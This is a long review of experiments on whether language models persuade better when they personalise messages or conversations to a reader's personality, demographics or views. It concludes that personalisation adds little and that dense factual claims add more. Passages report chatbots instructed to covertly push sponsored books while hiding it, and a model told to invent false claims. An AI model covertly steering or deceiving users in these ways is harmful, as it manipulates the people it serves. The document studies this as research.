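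People's responses differed much more in the second experiment. Shchetkina and Berman attribute this largely to better data, since the health systems had records of smoking, weight and past flu vaccinations that Walmart lacked. This information came from medical records rather than inferences from what people write, so the 18% is weak evidence about the value of an inferred personality.

There seems to be less to gain from targeting climate messages by party. *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages* tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. According to a reader's summary, the effects were typically 1 to 4 points and very similar across parties.

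There is less evidence on personality and AI. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and that the effect didn't vary detectably with their party or Big Five traits. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether an AI could argue people into wrong answers in physics, logic and probability. Scores on a questionnaire of susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether people were persuaded, and experts in a subject were no more resistant than anyone else.

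One trait in the questionnaire did predict resistance: people who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. That is nearly twice the b of 2 in the worked example, but it measures how persuadable people are, not which argument works best on them. If the drop is the same for every argument, choosing arguments by this trait gains nothing.

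## Experiments with single written messages

The targeting models that Tappin and Jacobs-Harukawa built could only choose among existing adverts. A language model can write a new message for each person, and some researchers expect this to make personalisation much more powerful.

Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz study persuasion at Northwestern and Columbia universities. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny says AI could give every person a message as well fitted as one from a salesperson who knew all about them, which he calls "the industrialization of influence". In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) expect language models to tailor messages effectively as well as cheaply, because people tend to write arguments that would persuade themselves, whereas a model has learned from a far wider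 range of people than any one writer could read.

Older research gives some support to the claim that microtargeting works. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a review of 702 experimental tests that found an average effect of r = 0.17 for matching a message to its audience. Salvi and colleagues write that most scholars agree microtargeting persuades, despite doubts about how much people's responses differ.

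Teeny thinks demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. An advertiser might promote a fantasy film to science-fiction fans because the genres seem similar, without knowing that some of them hate dragons and elves. On this view, AI should help most when it has information about people's values, tastes and personality. But even Kellogg Insight describes AI as more useful, for now, for choosing who sees an advert than for personalising the message.

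### Adverts matched to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants read both, rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale, and took a 30-question personality test. If matching adverts to personality works, more extraverted people should favour the extraverted advert more strongly.

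Among 120 people, each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference 0.40 standard deviations stronger (interval 0.16 to 0.63) for adverts written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted people's preferences, but agreeableness didn't. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects were smaller, at 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness. The researchers told some of these participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, which made no significant difference.

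The other experiments covered running shoes, exercise, climate speeches and a holiday. Of the 33 effects the team tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

The results were weaker when the researchers asked people how much they would pay. In one experiment, each additional standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to what people would pay for the iPhone in the extraverted advert. But participants had seen several adverts for the same phone, which may have encouraged them to compare the adverts. When 320 new participants each saw only one version, the matched advert still got better ratings, but its effect on what people would pay was close to zero and not statistically significant.

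Nearly all of these tests compare a message that suits the reader with one that suits somebody else. Only the last experiment included generic adverts. In that experiment, the researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, picked each person's most unusual trait, and had ChatGPT write adverts to suit it for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers. Compared with people who saw a generic advert first, people who saw the personalised Rome advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and would pay $117 more for the trip. The p-value of 0.037 implies a 95% confidence interval of about $7 to $226 for the price difference. For the trainers, personalisation made no significant difference to either measure.

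The generic adverts were also a weak comparison. For the Rome advert, ChatGPT was told only to write a short ad for a weekend getaway there. The generic example that Matz and colleagues publish has about 70 words and mentions the Colosseum, trattorias and luxury accommodation. The three personalised examples have between 95 and 120 words and are more vivid. The one for disorganised people invites them to sleep in and get lost in a maze of cobbled streets, which might also appeal to many organised people. The experiment could have tested this by showing that advert to everyone, but it had no group that saw adverts written for a different personality. The gain might therefore have come from the fit between advert and reader, or from the advert being longer and livelier.

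### What a small effect is worth at scale

Simchon and colleagues tested political messages. They took ten real Facebook adverts and used a language model to score how strongly the wording of each should appeal to people high in openness, the trait that covers curiosity and a taste for new experiences. British participants rated how persuasive each advert was, from 1 to 5, and took a questionnaire on their own openness. The researchers then calculated the mismatch between each person and each advert:

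mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

Here z means that both scores are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the advert's rating by 0.07 points in a sample of 440 people and by 0.08 points in another of about 800.

The team then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite adverts in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. Matching mattered less for these adverts. Each unit of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.03 points with ChatGPT and by 0.01 with GPT-3, and the GPT-3 effect was not statistically significant.

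Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted people as persuaded if they rated an advert above 3, the middle of the scale. Going from the median mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people. Going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more, and elections are often decided by smaller margins.

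The 2,490 figure seems to reflect the effect of the original adverts rather than the ones ChatGPT rewrote. If ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, roughly what the same team found in later experiments, raising everyone's rating by 0.08 points would move about 2,500 people in 100,000 past the midpoint of the scale. Raising it by 0.03 would move about 900.

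Those people have also only rated an advert slightly higher than before, which is a much smaller effect than changing their vote. And the simulation compares well-matched adverts with worse-matched ones, whereas a campaign without profiles would run its best generic advert. The argument about scale is otherwise sound, but it applies equally to generic messages. A campaign that reaches millions of people should care about a gain of a fraction of a point, whether it comes from profiles or from testing a few more drafts.

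### Warning people

If matched adverts have an advantage, one remedy is to tell people when an advert matches their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this in three experiments with 1,767 people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person saw 15 real political adverts: five that didn't match their personality, five that did, and five matching adverts with a pop-up warning. In the later experiments, the pop-up explained that the advert's style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader and that the advert was probably a result of microtargeting.

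On a five-point scale, matched adverts scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher than the others. The warning lowered the scores of matched adverts by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, and this drop was significant in just one of the experiments. The researchers suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. Participants also knew that their personality scores came from a survey they had answered, which is less unsettling than learning that a company has inferred them from their browsing.

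The comparison adverts that Carrella and colleagues call "non-targeted" were effectively mismatched, because highly open people saw adverts aimed at people low in openness and vice versa. The experiments show that warnings don't close the gap between matched and mismatched adverts, but not that matched adverts would beat a good generic one.

The researchers also treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, and so concluded that the warnings didn't matter. By that standard, the effect of mismatch in the earlier study would be practically zero too, since ChatGPT's adverts lost 0.03 points for each unit of mismatch.

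### Profiles made of demographics

Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's opinions and compared personalised messages with a stronger generic one. Their 8,587 American participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and engagement with politics. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while they waited. For the personalised messages, it received between one and nine of these facts about the reader, with instructions to use them in choosing its arguments, tone and style but never to mention them. For the mismatched messages, it received false facts. It received no facts for the generic message, but was still instructed to act as an expert in political persuasion and be as persuasive as possible.

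These are the persuasive effects in percentage points, compared with a control group that read no message:

| Issue | Generic | Personalised | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The generic message did significantly better than the personalised ones on China and NATO. The personalised messages' largest advantage over the generic one was on digital privacy, but it was not significant, and mismatched messages did equally well, so a good fit with the reader can't explain it. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, probably because nearly everyone already supported it.

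On average, personalised messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones (p = 0.226), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points. The result is compatible with personalisation doing harm, having no effect or helping slightly, but hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about a point.

Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly help. Each additional fact raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and no single attribute was significantly more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to personalised messages than younger people did. This age difference could be real, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, and one difference in six comparisons can easily turn up by chance.

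They offer three explanations for the overall result:

1. The best argument for a position may have little to do with who is reading it.
2. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe.
3. GPT-4 may reduce a group to its most common view and so write stereotyped messages.

Better models could fix the last two problems but not the first. The NATO result suggests that all three explanations may be partly right. In that case, GPT-4 was 4.7 points more persuasive with correct facts than with false ones, so it was clearly using them. But it was even more persuasive with no facts.

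GPT-4 may also not have personalised the messages much. Participants who got a message based on their own attributes were only 4.3 points more likely than those who got the generic one to think it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They were also 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

### Changing the style but keeping the argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from microtargeting. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the opinion each participant started with. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one tailored to their age, religion, income, occupation, city, party and other details. Two other groups had short conversations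 with the model.

Most of the four treatments moved opinions by similar amounts, between about 2.5 and 4 percentage points, although the researchers had expected the generic message to be the weakest. The one clear failure was a conversation about immigration in which the model encouraged people to examine their own reasons instead of giving them arguments. Neither personalisation nor conversation produced a clear gain over a single generic message. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for showed much the same pattern.

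To compare the treatments, the team had another model, GPT-4o, sum up the main argument of each text in a sentence. The generic and personalised messages differed in wording, but their main arguments were largely the same. Argyle and colleagues see this as a strength, because it separates the effect of tailoring from the effect of having a better argument. But it also limits how well the experiment can test the effect of choosing different arguments for different people. It is as if GPT-4 had rewritten the faster-journeys leaflet from the tram example in a style that retired people might like, when the gain in that example came from telling them about quieter streets.

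Hackenburg and Margetts explicitly told GPT-4 to choose its arguments to suit the reader, so the same objection applies less to their experiment.

### Donations and phone adverts

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* measured how much of a ten-cent bonus people gave to charity. Each participant read six social media posts for different cancer charities and could keep the bonus or divide some or all of it among them. The researchers sorted people into 24 types by age, gender, politics and religion. GPT-4.5 and human writers both wrote generic posts and posts personalised for these types. Each participant saw one generic, one personalised and one mismatched post from each kind of author.

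In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, the average personalised post got 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. The gain over the generic post was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent.

It is also unclear whether the AI posts contributed to the benefit of personalisation in the second experiment. The averages combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5, and the GPT-4.5 posts were reused from the first experiment. The human writers in the first experiment were students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all sorts of people, while those in the second were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* suggests that this closer match is the likely reason personalisation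 helped the second time, which would mean the benefit came from the human posts. Participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). But the effect of personalisation on donations didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts, so both may have contributed.

The six charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could have increased its charity's share by drawing money from the others, without making anyone more generous.

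Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line adverts for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. They showed 400 people one advert each, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness advert 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else, and were also keener to buy the phone. The neuroticism advert did no better with people high in neuroticism, who were if anything less inclined to buy, perhaps because an advert that plays on people's worries makes them more cautious.

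This design compares different people's reactions to the same advert. People high in openness might be readier to like any new phone. To test whether the advert's fit with their personality made the difference, the researchers would need to know how much similar people liked a generic advert.

### What counts as persuasion, and compared with what?

Teeny and Matz wrote a letter warning against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that it wasn't proof and pointed out that they had expected other models or methods to find an advantage. But the two sides still disagree about how to test for one.

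Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite. Matz and colleagues found that matching affected ratings more than it affected what people would pay, which suggests that ratings can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. Matz and colleagues think effects on behaviour may be smaller and need larger samples or repeated messages to detect.

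Carrella and colleagues defend using ratings. They cite research in which anti-vaping adverts that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. Their own questionnaire also asked whether people liked the advert and would click on its link. This is reasonable evidence that ratings can help identify good adverts, but it doesn't show that they accurately measure the benefit of personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

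The choice of comparison probably matters at least as much. Simchon's and Carrella's teams compared matched messages with less well matched ones, as did Matz and colleagues in all but their last experiment. As in the tram example, a gap between matched and mismatched messages doesn't mean that the matched message would beat a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts tested matched, mismatched and generic messages, and most of the difference came from the mismatched messages doing badly. Matz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for more comparisons with generic messages.

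Personalised messages clearly beat generic ones in two of the direct comparisons, the Rome adverts and the second donation experiment. They did not clearly do so with the trainers, the first donation experiment or either of Argyle and colleagues' political topics, and they did slightly worse on average in Hackenburg and Margetts's study. The generic message in the Rome experiment was also unusually weak. GPT-4 had much fuller instructions for its generic political messages, and these were much more persuasive than no message, as other research would predict. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that messages by language models changed attitudes even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

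### Personality or demographics?

Teeny and Matz also objected that a null result was to be expected from ten "simple sociodemographics", because personality and values reveal more about what will persuade someone. Hackenburg and Margetts found this puzzling, because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender play a large part in people's political attitudes and in how they receive messages, and because campaigns can actually obtain this information.

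Both sides may be right about different kinds of messages. A person's political party should matter more for an argument about sanctions on China, and a taste for nightlife should matter more for a message promoting a weekend in Rome. But the personality experiments can't settle the question, because they also differed from the political ones in their outcomes, comparisons and topics. A better test would give the same model either a person's personality scores or their demographics, and measure how much its messages change the same opinion.

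Personality is also much harder to infer. Matz and colleagues based their profiles on a 30-question test, and when participants retook it months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average. GPT-4's inferences from Facebook posts correlated with people's own scores at only 0.31. In the simple model of matching by a single trait, a persuader using these inferences would keep roughly a third of any advantage the questionnaire scores gave.

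A richer profile is useful only if the model can combine its parts. Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's whole personality profile, but it wrote one sentence each for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness rather than a message for someone with all of those traits. They therefore used a single trait per person.

### When everyone prefers the same version

Personality matching can also fail because it changes what the message is about. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments in China with 618 people in total. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, the vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness.

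The smartwatch adverts suggest why. For people low in openness, GPT-4 described health data, calls and payments. For people high in openness, it called the watch a timepiece of art and an extension of their individuality, but said little about what the watch could do, which a curious, artistic person might still want to know.

Xu and colleagues therefore fixed the main features that each message had to mention and let GPT-4 adapt only the style. Matching then worked for several traits and topics. This is probably the best evidence that careful instructions can make personality matching more dependable, although the study still tested whether people preferred the version written for their own type.

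But some versions appealed to people whatever their personality. In the first experiment, people strongly preferred the vaccine message written for people low in openness, by 0.8 to 1 standard deviation depending on the question. In the last experiment, people generally preferred an extraverted style for music festivals and an agreeable one for donations. When one version is this popular, a persuader can send it to everyone and get most of the benefit without knowing anyone's personality.

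### How small a gain could these experiments detect?

The political experiments were large, but not large enough to detect a small gain. Argyle and colleagues had just over 300 people read each kind of single message in each experiment. They asked for people's opinions both before and after, which let them reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 percentage points. For Hackenburg and Margetts, a difference had to be at least about 2.2 points to be significant. In much larger trials of persuasive conversations, personalisation added an estimated 0.43 points, a gain too small for either team to have detected.

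Small experiments are also likely to overestimate the effects they do find, because with only 297 people, an estimate has to be fairly large to be statistically significant. The $117 estimate for the weekend in Rome is probably too high for this reason. When the same people saw both the generic and the personalised advert, the difference in what they would pay was only $58.

The two sets of results are therefore less contradictory than they look. If personalisation adds a few tenths of a point to a strong political message and noticeably more to a bland holiday advert, both the null and the positive results are about what one would expect.

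### Newer models

Most of these experiments used very old models. Simchon's and Matz's teams used GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT. Hackenburg and Margetts used the July 2023 version of GPT-4, and Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2024. Even Xu and colleagues, who published in January 2026, used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. The newest model to write personalised messages was GPT-4.5, in the donation study, where participants rated its personalised posts no higher than its generic ones.

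Hackenburg and Margetts suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what personalisation by language models can do. That makes sense for the personalised messages, since newer models should be better at guessing what a particular reader cares about. But newer models also write better generic messages, so the added effect of personalisation will grow only if the personalised messages improve faster.

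A second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues provides some evidence on generic messages. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 to write phone adverts based on general principles of persuasion, such as citing experts or pointing out how many other people use the product. One of the researchers, who had no training in advertising, picked the best text for each principle, and an image generator made the pictures. The team then showed 800 people an AI advert beside one made by humans, without saying which was which.

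Participants preferred the AI adverts 59.1% of the time. The advantage was largest for adverts that cited experts, at 63.0%, and almost disappeared for those that stressed limited supply. As in many of the personality experiments, people only chose which advert they liked. In every age group, between 57% and 63% preferred the AI adverts, and men and women did so about equally, so knowing a person's age or gender would not have helped an advertiser decide which advert to show.

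## Experiments with persuasive conversations

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from conversation, but their experiments were much smaller. A profile might also be more useful in a conversation, since the model can choose a new argument to suit the person at every turn.

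### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

To test this, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or each other. Each ten-minute debate was about a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had been randomly assigned to argue, so some argued for something they didn't believe. They wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, then rated their agreement again.

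Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, could see six basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The table shows how participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent changed, compared with debates against a human who couldn't see these facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
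| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

The 81.2% is the difference between GPT-4 with a profile and a human without one. Giving GPT-4 a profile raised the odds by less, about 49%. The original paper reported p = 0.04 for that comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after the *Author Correction*.

The experiment was too small to settle whether a profile makes GPT-4 more persuasive. It had 12 combinations of opponent, profile and type of topic, with 50 debates in each, so the comparison of GPT-4 with and without a profile used 150 debates of each kind. If a profile did raise the odds by about 49%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference less than half the time. An 80% chance would have required about 350 debates of each kind.

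Results for particular types of topic are even less certain. With 50 debates on each side, the odds would have to roughly double for a difference to be significant. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the estimated odds were 64.2% higher for GPT-4 with a profile than for humans, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%. This difference wasn't significant, and *Personalized to Persuade* concludes that personalisation doesn't work on strong opinions, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

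The debate format also makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. People tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, except when they debated GPT-4 with a profile of them. The advantage of GPT-4 with a profile may have come partly from stopping people from convincing themselves of the side they argued, which is different from persuading someone who asks a chatbot a question. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without a profile, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues it raised.

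### Three ways of using a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three far larger experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The 42,357 participants, all adults in the UK, took part 76,977 times in total. Each time, they rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their opinion in writing, and talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

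The researchers decided at random whether to personalise the conversation, and tested three ways of doing it:

1. They added the person's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
2. They trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In about half of the training examples, the model also saw the earlier participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
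3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model could also see the person's data.

The third method is closest to the ideal targeting described earlier, in which a persuader learns from data which message works best on each kind of person and chooses messages accordingly.

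Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The 11 separate estimates behind this average run from −0.20 to 0.94, which is about as much variation as chance would produce if the true gain were the same every time. Pooling them by the type of training gives these figures:

| Training of the persuading model | Added effect of personalisation | 95% confidence interval |
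|---|---|---|
| None for persuasion | 0.39 | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| None, but a reward model picks replies | 0.58 | 0.09 to 1.07 |
| Imitation, and a reward model picks replies | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |

A reward model may make slightly better use of a profile, but the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. Even without a profile, picking replies with the reward model added 2.32 points on the models that the researchers could train themselves. Predicting which reply would work best therefore helped quite a lot, and knowing who would read it added little.

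A gain as small as 0.43 could mean either that people differ little in what persuades them or that they differ quite a lot but the models used the data badly. In the earlier calculation with two framings of a message, the gain was about 0.8br, where b measures how much the better framing depends on a trait and r measures how well the persuader can judge that trait. The first explanation corresponds to b = 0.54 and r = 1, and the second to b = 2 and r = 0.27.

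Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their experiments can't rule out the second, because the reward model selected only among replies written with the same persuasion strategy, so it couldn't select a story for one person and a list of statistics for another.

The profile seems to have helped much more in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where its estimated benefit was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with about 0.03 here. Both figures are relative to how much people's answers varied after accounting for their starting opinions. Much of the gap is probably due to chance, since the interval around the debate estimate includes 0.03. The debate format may also matter. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it had two chances to respond to what the person had written. A profile might help more when the model has so little opportunity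 to learn about someone by talking to them.

### What worked better than a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models to eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, rather than simply to be as persuasive as possible, raised its effect by 2.29 points (interval 1.84 to 2.75), more than five times what personalisation added. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

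The researchers attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. "The tram will carry 9,000 people a day" would count as a claim, but "trams are pleasant" would not. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies.

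Conversations could be persuasive even when some of the claims in them were false. When that model was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one of Meta's Llama models to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

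The strategies differed in more than the number of claims, so the pattern doesn't prove that information made some more persuasive than others. Better evidence comes from a later contest between AI and elite debaters, in which Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to human speed and length. Without these limits, replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. With about 51 words per reply and a typical delay of 92 seconds, AI was 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5) and only matched debaters who had been coached on how it argued. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects, but the combined loss was about ten times as large as the gain from personalisation in the earlier experiments.

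An instruction to use facts also doesn't help every model equally. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simple prompt and an information prompt in conversations about the US minimum wage and university fees for undocumented students. The choice of prompt had a significant effect, which varied by model.

Still, the importance of information helps to explain why profiles add so little. If a new fact about the cost of a tram line moves commuters and retired people by similar amounts, knowing which of them is reading doesn't help much. In one of the eight strategies, moral reframing, models were instructed to connect the argument to the audience's moral values, as advocates of psychological targeting recommend. This strategy did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

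### Removing facts and removing personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on policies, about which many people have no firm opinion. Voters usually know more about presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with about 6,500 people in total. Three were about national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the fourth was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate or one side of the ballot measure.

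In the US experiment, the chatbots moved preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that effect remained after about 41 days. In Canada and Poland they moved preferences by about 10 points.

The researchers then removed one feature of the chatbots at a time. According to a reader's summary of the paper, chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half of their effect in Canada and about 78% in Poland, which would be a drop from 9.9 points to about 2. Removing personalisation made no significant difference. According to *Personalized to Persuade*, the personalised chatbots tailored their answers to political preferences participants had stated beforehand.

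The result is good evidence that the chatbots didn't depend on personalisation, but it can't show that personalisation added nothing. If opinions varied as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a gain of 0.43 points would probably have gone undetected even with all 6,500 people in this one comparison.

A different analysis of the same research made personalisation look much more powerful. Lin and colleagues had language models label the strategies used in each transcript, then looked for which ones predicted a larger change of opinion. Personalisation and the use of facts were the strongest predictors. But people who talk freely about their lives give a chatbot more to personalise with, and they may also be more open to persuasion. That would produce a correlation even if personalising did nothing. The experiment that removed personalisation is better evidence, because the researchers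 controlled which chatbot each person got.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AI systems as equally persuasive whether they are telling the truth or lying. Lin and colleagues found that a conversation's accuracy didn't predict its effect, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned chatbots to lie would provide.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, unlike the people in the Reddit experiment covered in the next section. Knowing this could have made them more guarded or more willing to go along with what the researchers seemed to want.

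### Steering a purchase

People's choice of product may be easier to influence than their choice of president. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book from a large catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

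| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

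The last column gives what share of the books people named as promoted had actually been promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The chatbots in the second and third rows were the same, except that one had instructions to push sponsored books. Those instructions raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. None of the conditions varied the information the chatbot had about the shopper beforehand, so the increase can't be due to a profile. The labels and warning didn't significantly reduce the increase.

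Steering was fairly easy in this experiment, though. A random fifth of a large catalogue was sponsored, so the chatbot could probably find a suitable sponsored book for someone who asked for a historical crime novel. The book was also free. People in the persuasion groups were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, which suggests that the chatbot had not talked them into books they disliked. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

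A real shop has a smaller range of products it wants to push and may know what a customer has bought before. A profile could be more useful there, for example for finding the one customer in fifty who might like a particular overpriced lamp.

### What a chatbot learns from the conversation

In all of these experiments, a chatbot without a profile could still read what the person typed. Someone who opposes a tram line may begin by complaining about the cost, and the chatbot can then talk about cost. The experiments therefore measure what extra data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. The total effect of adapting could be much larger, which is the main objection to taking 0.43 points as the value of personalisation.

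It applies especially to the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the data consisted of the person's opinion and their reasons for it. Many people would explain these to a chatbot in their first message or two, so the model with the data had little advantage beyond getting this information slightly earlier.

Their later experiments are less open to the objection, because they also used facts that people rarely mention when discussing a policy, such as their age and education. The gain was similar, with pooled estimates of 0.36 points for the first experiment and 0.49 for the other two, a difference well within the margin of error. Single messages avoid the problem altogether because they involve no back-and-forth, and GPT-4's personalised messages on policy were not clearly more persuasive than its generic ones either.

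Whether profiling lets a persuader steer people depends on how much the persuader gains from having the profile. A law that stopped chatbot companies from using stored data to persuade people would remove the extra 0.43 points and leave the other 8.5. A user who hides their age and job but argues openly with a chatbot still gives it most of the information it can use to persuade them.

The total value of adapting is much harder to estimate. GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was 3.6 points larger in a conversation than in a single message, and some of that difference may come from answering people's actual objections. But a conversation also contains more text and more claims, and it holds people's attention for longer.

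In deep canvassing, one of the eight strategies, the model was told to draw out the person's views thoroughly before arguing, which should have given it the most to adapt to. The strategy did about 1.5 points worse than the basic instruction in the first round of conversations. The information may have helped, but not enough to make up for the time spent asking questions instead of arguing.

Another strategy described all the others to the model and let it choose between them during the conversation. In the second round of conversations, this added about 0.9 points to the effect of the basic instruction, while telling the model to use facts added about 2.6. Either the best strategy doesn't vary much from person to person, or the models were bad at recognising what each person needed.

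In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. This advantage is modest, and it may come from using several techniques on everyone instead of matching them to individuals.

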